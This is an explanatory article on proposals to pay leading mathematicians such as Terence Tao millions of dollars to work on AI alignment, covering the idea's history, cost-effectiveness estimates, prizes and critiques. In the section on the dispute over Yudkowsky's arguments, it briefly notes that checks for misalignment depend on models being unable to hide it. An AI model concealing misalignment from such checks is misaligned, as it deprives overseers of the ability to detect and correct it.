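# Proposals to pay world-leading mathematicians millions of dollars to work on AI alignment

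## What is proposed, and who has proposed it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Since at least 2014, people who worry that a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe have suggested offering the world's best mathematicians millions of dollars each to work on alignment for a fixed period, usually a year. The money would come from a foundation or donor that funds efforts to reduce the chance of catastrophe from AI. The mathematicians would keep it whatever came of their work, whereas a prize is paid only for a result. The offer also differs from an ordinary research grant, which goes to scientists who already want to do the work and have applied for the money.

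The proposal to pay world-leading mathematicians millions of dollars to work on AI alignment appears in forum comments, a competition entry, a long FAQ and reports of private conversations, and its terms vary considerably among them. No funder is publicly known to have made such an offer.

Most versions focus on winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, which goes every four years to between two and four people under 40. The medallist named most often by far is Terence Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who won in 2006. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, several users explained that by "Tao" they just meant brilliant mathematicians in general. Others meant Tao himself and pointed to the breadth of his interests. He has worked on image processing, analysed mathematically how a boat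 sails into the wind, and explored whether a fluid could in principle carry out computations. One user found the fixation on Tao irritating and thought Peter Scholze, a 2018 medallist, was the better choice, but said Scholze was surely too busy to be interested.

Tao is a slightly awkward symbol for a proposal that depends on money. In 2014 he was among the first winners of a new multi-million-dollar mathematics prize. According to a New York Times report relayed on an American Mathematical Society blog, he tried to talk the donor, Yuri Milner, out of it, suggested a larger number of smaller prizes, and called the size of the award "ridiculous". He also said he might put some of the money into open-access journals. Supporters of the offer could cite that last remark, because they argue in part that a mathematician with no wish to be rich may still have projects to fund.

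### How the idea developed

An early effort to bring mathematicians into the field sought young people rather than famous professors. In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that soon became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted people who could invent new mathematics. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* gives its reasons for looking among the young: they were more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, had not yet settled into careers and status games, and were better at inventing mathematics.

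The figure of $10 million appeared two years later, in a comment on VipulNaik (2014), *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, which asked why organisations that say they lack talented people, and not money, don't raise their pay. A user called CronoDAS asked whether anyone could name a living person whom MIRI would like to hire if money were no object, suggested Tao as a possibility, and asked whether he would leave his university for $10 million a year. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's chief executive, replied that Tao would be good if he became interested in the subject, but that a researcher without that interest would end up doing whatever suited his own curiosity or career. Muehlhauser knew of no star mathematician who wanted to do the work but only for a high salary. If he found one who looked like a good hire, he wrote, he would ask MIRI's donors for the money.

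In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote from experience that the main difficulties with superstar salaries were the morale of other staff and the attitude of funders, ahead of any real lack of talent. Muehlhauser agreed, and worried that donors might prefer "martyr-ish salaries". Colbourn's later version, described below, avoids the morale problem by setting up a separate fellowship, so that staff don't work alongside colleagues who earn fifty times as much.

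The idea came up again twice in November 2021. Spartz (2021), in *I’ll pay you a $1,000 bounty*, asked for ideas on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. On 3 November Greg Colbourn, a member of that movement, replied with a proposal he had already posted on MIRI's Facebook page. He suggested offering the world's best mathematicians, such as Tao, about $5 million each to work on AI alignment for a year, and perhaps opening the offer to every Fields medallist. David Manheim objected the next day that money is not what motivates mathematicians at that level. Colbourn asked how many of them had ever turned down a really large sum, and whether a hundred million dollars, a billion, or a commitment of only three months would make a difference. The extreme figures in his later FAQ come from this exchange, as does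 the idea of a fellowship, which another user suggested, arguing that it could quickly become one of the most prestigious in the world.

Later that month a LessWrong user asked whether anyone had considered paying Tao $10 million to work on alignment for a year, which people there used to joke about, or else just asking him to. Yudkowsky answered that MIRI would certainly pay Tao if he turned up wanting to do the work. Another user doubted that $10 million would have much effect on Tao, but thought many theorists would jump at a sabbatical with no strings attached, and proposed an open invitation to all world-class mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. This plan relies on the appeal of free time and could cost far less per person, but the funder would give up most of its say over what the visitors do. One participant in the thread wanted newcomers to pass a trial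 project first. Another thought it would be laughable to go to the effort of recruiting Tao only for some group of alignment researchers to judge him a poor fit, when the field had not settled on an approach of its own.

In June 2022 a user who signed as P. asked on LessWrong whether anyone had contacted Tao, posted a draft email to him, and gave readers until 23 June to object. Many objected that the draft was pushy and feared that a series of emails from strangers would make Tao lose patience with the subject. Some had raised the same worry in 2021, calling it the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action alone, someone takes it more often than is best, because the most optimistic person acts. P. dropped the plan after hearing that someone better placed was about to approach Tao. The thread contains no report of the outcome.

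The largest version of the proposal by headcount came from a user who suggested paying 100 leading mathematicians and machine-learning researchers $1 million each to spend a year working only on a solution to AI alignment, and promising $100 million to whoever found one. The salaries would cost as much as the bounty, but the funder would owe the bounty only if someone succeeded. Part of the user's argument was that even if all 100 failed, many might keep working on their own in the hope of winning the bounty, and some would tell their colleagues that the problem was serious.

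### Colbourn's FAQ

Colbourn (2023) gives the fullest version in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, which he wrote between November 2021 and November 2022 while collecting objections from people in the field. He also entered a short version, *Megastar salaries for AI alignment work*, in a 2022 competition for project ideas run by the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In that entry, he proposes pay on the scale of top athletes, actors and musicians for about a year of full-time effort, and specifies that the pay does not depend on results.

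In the FAQ, the basic offer is still $5 million for a year's work, by invitation only, but contracts could be as short as three months and payments as large as $1 billion. Colbourn would let candidates set their own fee. He would also compensate their employers if they needed it. In his example, Tao gets $10 million and UCLA gets $5 million, so one year of Tao's work costs $15 million. Another variant adds a prize, with $5 million for a year's work on a well-specified sub-problem and another $5 million for solving it.

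Colbourn's list of people who might be invited is much longer than in his 2021 comment. It includes Nobel laureates, competitive programmers such as Gennady Korotkevich, sought-after engineers, olympiad winners, and champions at board games and video games. His general rule is to make the offer to anyone whom a panel of top alignment researchers would put on their dream team and who would otherwise be unlikely to work on the problem. He had suggested this rule on the same day as his first comment in 2021. In the FAQ he uses it to sidestep the dispute over whether ability in pure mathematics is what alignment needs, and to address worries that prize winners may be too old to adjust to a new field and that past success is an unreliable guide. But the rule depends heavily on the panel's ability to spot talent for a kind of work that nobody has yet done successfully. Yudkowsky had written that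 paying $5 million apiece to recognised geniuses from other fields would not produce great alignment work. Colbourn replied that this might be true, but that somebody should at least try it.

Before anyone signed a contract, guests would attend a two-week retreat, all expenses paid, in a pleasant place where they could bring their families. They would spend the first week on assigned reading and the second in seminars, brainstorming sessions and dinners with alignment researchers. Those who showed real interest would then be offered a longer sabbatical. Colbourn guessed that a week with the core readings might be enough of an introduction because alignment is a pre-paradigmatic field, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on its central problems or on what counts as progress, so a newcomer has less to catch up on than in an established science. He also hoped that a large and prestigious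 offer would lead people to engage with the problem closely enough to get hooked on it, an effect usually called nerd-sniping.

Fellows would mostly work from home, with access to a shared house and passes to the main research organisations. They would not have to publish. Colbourn feared that published results might help capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer, so he suggested that fellows report in confidence to a small committee. He recognised that this would fit poorly with his wish for a university to host the fellowship. His other main fear was adverse selection, meaning that most of those who accepted would be very clever people who saw an easy way to get rich with no results expected. To guard against this, he proposed vetting candidates and asking each for a rough research plan before the fellowship proper.

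Colbourn cared nearly as much about who made the offer as about its size. He wanted it to come with the backing of a well-known academic institute, or of a billionaire or senior official of high standing, because an approach from a lone crypto millionaire might look like a crank's and damage the field's reputation. His fallback, which he called Plan B, was to raise about $10 million from a few individuals, or through an online collective that pools cryptocurrency (the "TerryTaoDAO"), and then approach Tao with the money in hand. He said he would contribute a significant fraction of his own net worth.

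### What became of it

No such backer came forward. Colbourn last edited the text on 4 November 2022 and was about to publish it when FTX collapsed that month. The exchange's philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, had been one of the more plausible sources of money. It had recently promised $500,000 for any published analysis that moved its own estimates past set thresholds. One such estimate was a 15% probability of an AI catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, which an analysis would have to move down to 7% or up to 35%. Colbourn had taken the fund's larger prizes, of up to $1.5 million, as a sign that sums like the ones he proposed were becoming thinkable. After the collapse, he felt it was quite inappropriate to talk about spending so much.

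He published the FAQ, unrevised, on 30 March 2023. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and he had concluded that it was too late for a plan like this to be the best response to the danger. He now gave priority to a global moratorium on developing AGI, though he still hoped somebody would take up the fellowship. In a note the next day, he added that he had made many private inquiries before publishing and had found nobody who was willing to run the fellowship or had similar plans.

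One reader asked whether the main AI-risk funders had shown no interest even in a pilot. Colbourn replied that people at those organisations knew of the idea but none was keen enough to try even the two-week retreat, and he thought a general aversion to downside risk was probably a factor. A retreat would cost a small fraction as much as one fellowship, so expense alone does not explain the refusals. Another reader, who had a master's degree from Oxford, offered to work on alignment for a year for $250,000, a twentieth of the basic figure, and argued that people like him were more realistic hires than Tao. Colbourn wanted evidence that this reader was worth the money.

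In the same exchange with the first reader, Colbourn doubted that conditions had changed enough to revive the plan. Governments had set up AI safety institutes that were attracting top talent, and he had grown more sceptical that any such long shot would succeed in the time left. He wrote that the fellowship had been the best idea of 2022, but that the best idea of 2024 was PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems.

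Since then the proposal seems to have dropped out of public discussion. In April 2026, Tao and five colleagues received a $250,000 seed grant to develop an AI system that can act as a research partner in mathematics, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant* (2026). Split evenly, that is about $42,000 each, less than 1% of Colbourn's basic figure. Tao also advises Renaissance Philanthropy's AI for Math Fund, which makes grants of up to $1 million for projects of up to two years and has the trading firm XTX Markets as its founding donor. Both projects are about using AI to do mathematics, not alignment research.

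Some AI-risk funders could afford the cheaper versions of the offer today. The most obvious is Coefficient Giving, which took that name in late 2025. It granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so it could easily afford $5 million or $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gives away tens of millions of dollars a year and could fund one or two such fellowships. The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes far smaller grants. No AI-risk funder is known to have given an individual anything close to a billion dollars.

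The proposals differ from these funders' usual practice more in how they find people than in how much they pay. Open Philanthropy (2025), now Coefficient Giving, invited applications in 21 areas of technical AI safety research. It starred the topics it most wanted to fund, including ways of tricking models into misbehaving, and told applicants to avoid others, for which it set a high bar. Applicants had to know the field well enough to choose a topic and write a proposal, so the mathematicians Colbourn had in mind would not have applied.

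## Whether the offer is cheap relative to the stakes

Supporters of the offer mostly defend it on expected value. Colbourn admits that $5 million a year is a lot to pay per hour of thinking, and replies that this would be the best thinking anyone could buy and that the stakes are as high as they get. To judge that reply, it helps to separate the quantities involved. A simple formula for the expected value of making one offer is:

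value = a(q·d·V − C) − F − H

Here a is the chance that the mathematician accepts, q is the chance that the work is useful if they accept, d is how much useful work lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and V is the value of averting the catastrophe. C is the payment, F is the cost of making the approach, such as staff time, travel and perhaps a retreat, and H is the expected harm from the whole exercise.

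The payment is inside the brackets because the funder owes it only if the mathematician accepts. If the mathematician refuses, the funder has spent only F, though the approach may also have done some harm. A low chance of acceptance therefore lowers both the expected gain and the expected cost. When David Manheim objected that money doesn't motivate mathematicians at this level, he was in effect arguing that a is small, which isn't reason enough to reject the proposal if asking is cheap and harmless. The usefulness of the work once someone accepted and the size of H matter much more.

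### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that $1 billion of ordinary grants cuts the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. Then $5 million of the same grants cuts it by 0.005 points, and a $5 million hire has to do at least that well on average. The hires could meet that average even if most of them achieved nothing. If only one hire in a hundred does useful work, that person has to cut the probability by at least half a point.

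At $1 billion per point, V is $100 billion, the cost of the whole reduction if a funder could keep buying it at that rate. Let d be half a point, a be 5% and F be $50,000. For several values of q, the table gives the offer's value and the expected harm that would cancel it.

| Chance of useful work (q) | Value of the offer before harm | Added probability of catastrophe that cancels it |
| --- | --- | --- |
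| 0.5% | −$175,000 | already negative |
| 1% | −$50,000 | already negative |
| 2% | $200,000 | 2 in a million |
| 5% | $950,000 | 9.5 in a million |
| 10% | $2.2 million | 22 in a million |

The answer changes when q is 1.2%. If q is 2%, even a 1% chance of acceptance would cover the cost of asking. But at that q, a two-in-a-million rise in the probability of catastrophe would cancel the gain, and nobody can estimate q or H anywhere near that precisely.

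### Why high stakes do not settle it

The usual reply is that V is far larger than $100 billion. The Stanford economist Charles Jones used standard cost-benefit methods to estimate how much the United States should spend on reducing AI's existential risk. According to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum summary of his paper, he starts from the fact that US policymakers value a statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, and he concludes that the country should spend at least 1% of GDP a year. Jones, whom Gilson (2026) interviewed, doesn't claim to know the exact figure.

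At $100,000 per person, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion to about 340 million Americans. On that valuation, a $5 million fellowship pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 1.5 in a billion. So does almost anything else that lowers the risk at all, including a second fellowship for someone less famous. A funder with a limited budget has to choose among these options by comparing how much risk reduction each dollar buys, because V multiplies all of them equally and drops out of the comparison. V also multiplies most of H, because the harms that critics fear are mainly increases in the same risk, so higher stakes increase the damage from a harmful offer as well as the benefit of a good one.

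The offer should therefore be compared with what a funder would have to pay elsewhere for the same reduction in risk. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, participants guessed how much funders should pay to remove 0.01 percentage points of existential risk. The questioner was comfortable with $100 million and leaned weakly against $1 billion, while another participant thought $1 billion reasonable. The worked example implies a price of only $10 million, which is 10 to 100 times lower than these guesses. To be worth the money, a $5 million hire would have to cut the risk by 0.0005 percentage points at the $100 million price, or by 0.00005 points at the $1 billion price.

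The questioner later described the figures as off-the-cuff and worried about large decisions resting on them. Another participant tried valuing the whole future directly and got between $70 billion and $100 trillion for the same 0.01-point reduction, depending mostly on how steeply one discounts future years. The participant noted, however, that these sums were upper bounds that matter little in practice, because there are probably cheaper ways to get the reduction.

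### What $5 million buys in 2026

The sum that the title of Colbourn's FAQ calls "a ridiculous amount of money" is no longer ridiculous by the standards of the AI labour market. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, about $250 million over four years, a rate at which $5 million would cover about a month.

The offer can also be compared with what staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have pledged to give away. The company went public in November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that about half the staff take part in its share-donation programme, with pledges worth an estimated $23 billion. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If the pledges all come from current staff, the average participant has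 pledged more than $8 million, which is more than Colbourn proposed to pay a Fields medallist for a year. Early employees with very large holdings no doubt pull that average up.

One of Colbourn's readers wrote that it would be a strong argument for the project if big technology companies found such salaries cost-effective. The companies evidently do now, but they mostly pay them to people with a record in the work they are hired to do, and they can tell fairly soon whether a model has improved. An AI-risk funder hiring a number theorist would have neither advantage.

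A $5 million offer has also become smaller relative to funders' budgets. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, so $5 million is less than half of what it committed on an average day that month.

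Much more money could follow. At the share price of 23 November, Canelakes put Anthropic's charitable commitments at about $144 billion, counting its Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and the company's matching shares. The seven co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their equity, though the company's filing describes those pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. If safety money becomes plentiful, funders will use up their best opportunities and each additional dollar will achieve less, so the offer won't have to be as cost-effective to be worth funding.

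Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Coefficient Giving has the same difficulty, and writes in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it and other funders don't receive promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. This helps the case for actively recruiting people. But the gaps Coefficient Giving lists include policy work in neglected countries, better specifications for model behavior, and information security, and none of these obviously calls for a mathematician.

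### Junior researchers

At $250,000 a year each, the amount one of Colbourn's readers asked for, $5 million would pay for 20 junior researchers for a year. Not all of them would produce as much as an established researcher. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a first-year University of Pennsylvania student's attempt to estimate the value of one early career in the field, uses data from Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output, or 0.3 times the average per head. If new recruits work at that rate, 20 of them would produce as much as six average researchers, and a medallist would have to match that in a year to be worth the same $5 million.

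Whether one person can do so depends on how unevenly talent is spread. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that looked into alignment prizes in 2022, reported a common belief that the top 1% to 5% of researchers produce most of the valuable insights. If the top 5% produce half of them, each is worth ten average researchers, and a medallist needs a 60% chance of joining that group to match the 20 juniors. If the top 1% produce half, each is worth 50, and a 12% chance is enough. These calculations assume that a medallist who doesn't reach the top group produces nothing, and that none of the juniors turns out to be exceptional.

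The student's calculation also gives a rough check on d. It puts the field's total effort at about 15,000 researcher-years and assumes that each doubling of effort cuts the risk by 5% of its current level, which nobody has measured. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, as the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated in 2022, one more average researcher-year lowers it by roughly 0.0001 percentage points. A medallist would have to do the work of about 40 average researchers to reach the 0.005 points in the worked example. The 20 juniors would also fall well short, costing about $70 million per 0.01 points, close to the lower of the forum's guesses. So the worked example is probably too generous to ordinary grants. A member of Samotsvety has since pointed out two errors in the original inputs, including a figure of 0.75% wrongly attributed to the group. The student now endorses the calculation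 only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

Hiring juniors takes supervisors as well as money. MATS Research, part of an organisation that trains newcomers to the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. By the student's account, applications to MATS have been growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people working in the field has been growing only 1.25-fold. Twenty more juniors would have to compete for the same few supervisors.

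Colbourn thinks it would be silly to supervise a great mathematician like a junior researcher, and wants experienced people to serve only as a sounding board. If that is right, a medallist would take up less of their time, the scarcest resource, than 20 juniors would. But his retreat would also take up their time, some of it spent on guests who don't go on to work on alignment. He answers that none of them can see a way to a full solution, so they can hardly do better than help someone who might. That argument is persuasive only if the newcomer has a better chance of finding a solution than they do.

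### Prizes

A prize seems to avoid the main risk of the offer, because the funder pays only for a result. Rethink Priorities evaluated a contest worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Its evaluator, who had no background in prizes or technical alignment, spent about 16 hours on the evaluation and was "mildly excited" about the contest, provided that somebody ran it especially well.

The estimate starts from the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems. The author took a figure of one million hours for the work people had put into one of them, P versus NP, and multiplied it by seven. An alignment prize that did reasonably well might attract one-fortieth of that total, or 175,000 hours. At that level of effort, a $1 billion prize would cost about $5,700 per hour and a $100 million prize about $570. The author gave a 5% chance to a very favourable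 case, in which the prize would attract ten times as many hours and each hour would cost a tenth as much.

At the same 2,000 working hours a year, Colbourn's basic offer costs $2,500 per hour, more than the $100 million prize and less than the $1 billion one. These figures are a poor guide to the quality of the work, and AI systems can now do some mathematics for far less. If nobody solved the problem, the only cost of the prize would be administering it, though the author warned that an unclaimed prize could embarrass a young field.

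The author had serious doubts about the estimate. The Millennium Prizes attract mathematicians largely because of their prestige, so they may be a poor baseline, and data from earlier machine-learning contests would have been better. It was unclear whether researchers could agree on any question worth so much money. Judging would be hard too, since outsiders are unlikely to spend years on a problem if winning depends on whether five alignment researchers like their answer. The author also thought that very large salaries for alignment researchers might be a better use of the money, because a salary secures nearly full-time work, while a prize might get only ten hours of someone's spare time.

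A prize requires a precisely stated problem with a clear test of success, and it works best for problems close to engineering. A salaried fellow can help find the problem, which gives the offer an advantage in a pre-paradigmatic field, but the funder then has no simple way to tell whether it got its money's worth.

A more unusual plan is meant to be useful even if the researchers fail. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* proposes paying the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, with another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers can't refute. Most would probably make no progress, and would then be readier to agree that the problem is real and unsolved. In the formula, this benefit doesn't depend on q. Commenters expected many of the thousand to decide instead that they had solved the problem, and to argue bitterly with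 the judges. The proposal also acknowledges that it might set off a race to build AGI. One commenter suggested that running the programme well for 50 influential researchers might be worth more than running it badly for a thousand. A celebrated mathematician who tried and failed might also persuade some people, though perhaps fewer of those who build AI.

### How the offer could do harm

Adverse selection matters mainly because it could lower q. C already covers the $5 million lost on a fellow who takes the money and does nothing. But the people who accept may be a worse group than the people invited, so the funder should estimate q for those who accept, not for Fields medallists in general. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities similarly suggested that the people most drawn by prize money may not be the best researchers. If so, raising the fee could increase a but reduce q. Colbourn's remedy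 of vetting candidates and asking for a research plan should catch people who want an easy year. It is less likely to catch a sincere candidate with a bad plan, because alignment researchers don't agree on what a good plan looks like.

Colbourn took the drift of talent into capabilities research more seriously, and wrote that it "could be a defeater". A fellow might develop a taste for wealth, or conclude that the danger is small, and leave to build AGI. He pointed to OpenAI as a precedent. But he also argued that companies already spend so much on capabilities that the fellowship would add little to that work, while shifting the balance of funding towards safety. The pay packages above strengthen his reply, since a mathematician who wants to get rich from AI no longer needs a charity's help. The fellowship could still do harm by interesting someone in AI who would otherwise never have thought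 about it.

Safety work can also speed up AI. One commenter on the student's calculation believed that much past safety research had been harmful because it made AI easier to commercialise, and wished that researchers had done more theory. That criticism slightly favours hiring mathematicians, who would be more likely to work on theory.

Low-quality research may be the most underrated harm. Colbourn worried about work that looks clever and that everyone feels obliged to take seriously, but that misses the real problem. He thought this more likely when a funder picks people for general brilliance rather than knowledge of alignment. He still considered the situation urgent enough to tolerate a good deal of "fake" research to get more of the best kind. Another commenter on the student's calculation was harsher, arguing that nonsense is never neutral because it uses up other people's attention.

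If that commenter is right, each unsuccessful fellowship does harm as well as costing money. With a q of 2%, there are 49 failures for every success, so the gain in the worked example disappears if the average failure raises the risk by a little under a hundredth as much as a success lowers it. Fame makes this worse, because researchers can ignore a weak paper by an unknown student, but many would feel they had to read one by a Fields medallist. Confidential reports to a small committee, which Colbourn prefers, would limit some of the damage, but fewer people would be able to spot the mistakes.

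The remaining harm can occur even if every mathematician refuses. Clumsy or repeated approaches could use up a mathematician's patience with the subject, and a story about an absurd sum of money could make the field look unserious. The unilateralist's curse applies here. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group of well-meaning people who each estimate an action's value with some random error and act if their estimate is positive. If the action is actually harmful, by an amount equal to the typical size of the errors, one person alone wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% in a group of four and over 80% in a group of ten.

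Thousands of people read the forums where the idea circulated, and any of them could have written to Tao. If anything, the model understates the problem, because it covers only whether somebody acts, and each additional email to a busy mathematician does a bit more damage. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their reasoning first, defer to the group, or act only if the action looks good by a wide margin. P. roughly followed the first two suggestions, asking LessWrong readers for objections to a plan to email Tao and then dropping it.

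*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, points out that its authors concede that history does not clearly support such caution. Under their model, good projects also fail too often when any one member of a group can block them, because the most pessimistic member decides. Colbourn's preferred version needed a funder, a prestigious host and a panel of experts to agree, so any one of them could block it. Requiring all three to agree protects the field's goodwill but makes it harder to find out whether the offer would have worked.

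## Whether mathematical brilliance carries over to alignment

In the worked example, the offer broke even at about a 1.2% chance that a mathematician who accepted would do useful work. Whether the real chance is higher depends largely on how far the abilities that make a great mathematician also make a good alignment researcher, which nobody has measured. People who argue about it mostly reason from their own ideas of what alignment research requires, and those ideas differ a lot.

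### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky made the best-known argument against the offer in June 2022, in point 40 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The argument is about people with legible achievements, meaning ones that outsiders can recognise, such as a checked proof or a major prize.

Yudkowsky argues that recognized geniuses come from fields with tight feedback loops. A mathematician can find out whether a proof is right, and so can everyone else, which is how the world learns that the mathematician is a genius. Someone who excels under those conditions may do less well where good and bad results look alike. Yudkowsky also faults these people for choosing a field where their talent would be easy to see, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. And he thinks alignment takes mental equipment ("the mysterious gears") so rare that any given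 genius probably lacks it.

Yudkowsky also argues that the recruits, once paid, probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties lie or what needs doing, and couldn't tell good work from bad. The funders couldn't either, unless he evaluated everything himself, which he said he lacked the stamina to do. He thinks the whole field lacks a "recognition function", a way to identify real progress if it happened, and he expected a billion dollars to buy mostly noise.

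The point about feedback is a reason to treat a Fields Medal as poor evidence of talent for alignment, but not a reason to think medallists are worse at it than anyone else. Mathematicians also go without feedback for longer than the argument implies, since they can work on a hard problem for years before learning whether their approach was any good. The point about judging the work is more serious, because even if a recruit turned out to be brilliant at alignment, nobody would know to build on what they had done.

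Yudkowsky concedes that high-powered people are more likely than a random stranger to make core contributions, especially if they are still in their twenties, are genuinely interested and have done the reading. In his description of a world that survives AI, half the people who would have gone into string theory work on alignment instead and make real progress. But those people entered the field early and without a $5 million offer. Few mathematicians win a Fields Medal in their twenties, and Colbourn wanted people who would otherwise be unlikely to work on the problem, so Yudkowsky's concession applies to almost nobody on Colbourn's list.

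In the preceding point, Yudkowsky goes further and doubts that anyone who needed a persuasive argument to notice the danger will do real alignment work, which would rule out nearly every recruit. Eight researchers at Google's AI laboratory responded to the whole list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), and most of them rejected this claim. One wrote that every existing research field seems to contradict it. That is surely right, since oncologists do useful research on cancer without each having discovered the disease. On the point about hiring geniuses, the only comment was "Not sure (what have we tried?)".

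Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, disputed the premise about feedback in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he expected researchers to learn a lot beforehand from experiments, toy models of alignment failures, and trial and error. If he is right, a newcomer used to quick feedback would be less out of place. However, that feedback would come from experiments on AI models, which most pure mathematicians have never run, so a funder would have less reason to seek out mathematicians.

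The dispute was still going in April 2026. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* argued that the methods used on GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4, because researchers only have to manage each step from one model to the next. A commenter replied that Anthropic's checks for misalignment rely substantially on its models being unable to hide it, and that this signal is becoming less reliable as the models improve. There is now plenty of feedback on current models, but people disagree about how much it reveals about later ones.

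### Judging the work

The claim that funders can't tell good work from bad is a special case of an argument the alignment researcher John Wentworth made in *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020). In any field where outsiders can't easily judge performance, many people will claim to be experts, and some will sincerely believe they are. Buyers who aren't already experts can't pick out the real ones, however much money they have. Paying for lessons doesn't solve the problem, because they can't tell which teachers are good.

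Wentworth's example comes from 1774, when smallpox was spreading through Europe. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, infected his wife and two children with cowpox because dairy workers knew it protected against smallpox, and none of the three ever caught the disease. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that May. He could have offered a fortune for protection, but he had no way to tell Jesty from the faith healers and snake-oil sellers, and his doctors would probably have warned him against Jesty. In a follow-up, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth says Jeff Bezos is in the same position, because somebody may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer in five years, but Bezos can't tell who.

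Even so, the king was better placed than an AI-risk funder, because he could in principle have tried several treatments on volunteers and waited to see who fell ill. Wentworth recommends running such trials and learning the subject first-hand. A funder can do some of that with present-day models, but if Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, the most important trial will come too late to help.

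Some commenters on Wentworth's essay were more hopeful, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Computer scientists believe this is true of a large class of problems, and it is usually true in mathematics, where a competent reader can check a proof that took a genius to find. A funder could rely on this wherever someone can state part of alignment as a theorem. Another participant replied that for some problems checking is not easier, and that those are the ones where hiring an expert fails. A correct proof also doesn't show that the theorem applies to real AI systems, and alignment researchers disagree about that more than about the mathematics.

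Wentworth suggests that, as a rough guide, a buyer without expertise should favour people with a personal stake in the result, as Jesty had, or hobbyists, who do the work well without pay. The offer does badly on both counts, because the funder owes the money whatever the result, and the candidates are by design people who weren't already working on alignment unpaid. A mathematician who came to believe in the danger would have as large a stake as anyone, but that belief would then motivate them more than the money.

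Yudkowsky had a little more hope for a credible promise to pay large sums afterwards to anyone who had produced good alignment work, with separate funding for people who might produce some later. Paying afterwards gives the judges more time and more evidence, but it still requires finding people who can judge the work.

### What kind of ability alignment needs

In the November 2021 LessWrong exchange about paying Tao $10 million, users disagreed about whether mathematical brilliance would carry over to alignment. One user argued that a shortage of mathematical thinking wasn't holding alignment back. The user said that the people whose ideas Yudkowsky valued tended to have a long-standing curiosity about philosophy and the big picture, and that their main skill was using existing knowledge to build mental models that predict well in new domains. Mathematicians, in the user's view, explore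 a domain that is already known. The user suggested that political forecasting in times of rapid change might come closer to measuring the skill, and would have been more excited about Tao if he had a forecasting hobby.

A second user replied that the most famous mathematicians are famous because they invented new domains of thought, whereas forecasters mostly aggregate data and expert opinion and might even be hurt by too much creativity. The user added that many great mathematicians of the past century had rather naive political views but still solved technical problems in new ways. The user also thought the best mathematicians might easily be more than a thousand times as good as an average researcher.

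Tao supports the second user's view better than most medallists would. One participant cited his analysis of sailing into the wind as a sign that he can model messy phenomena mathematically, and another said this was one of the main skills they cared about in conceptual alignment research. Still, a sailing boat obeys known physics, and anyone can check the answer by sailing one. The second user also pointed to Christiano, who won top honours in the leading North American mathematics contest for undergraduates and works much like a theoretical physicist. But Christiano chose alignment early in his career, so he is the kind of person Yudkowsky had already made an exception for.

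The first user then conceded that mathematical genius might be quite highly correlated with greatness in alignment research, but thought people probably couldn't tap that potential after a whole career in pure mathematics. Nobody wins a Fields Medal on the side while obsessing over something else, and the user thought that getting big questions right takes a similar obsession. In a parallel discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about who might be a modern John von Neumann, one participant pointed out that von Neumann had worked across several sciences and many areas of mathematics, so paying someone like him would differ from paying someone who only does mathematics.

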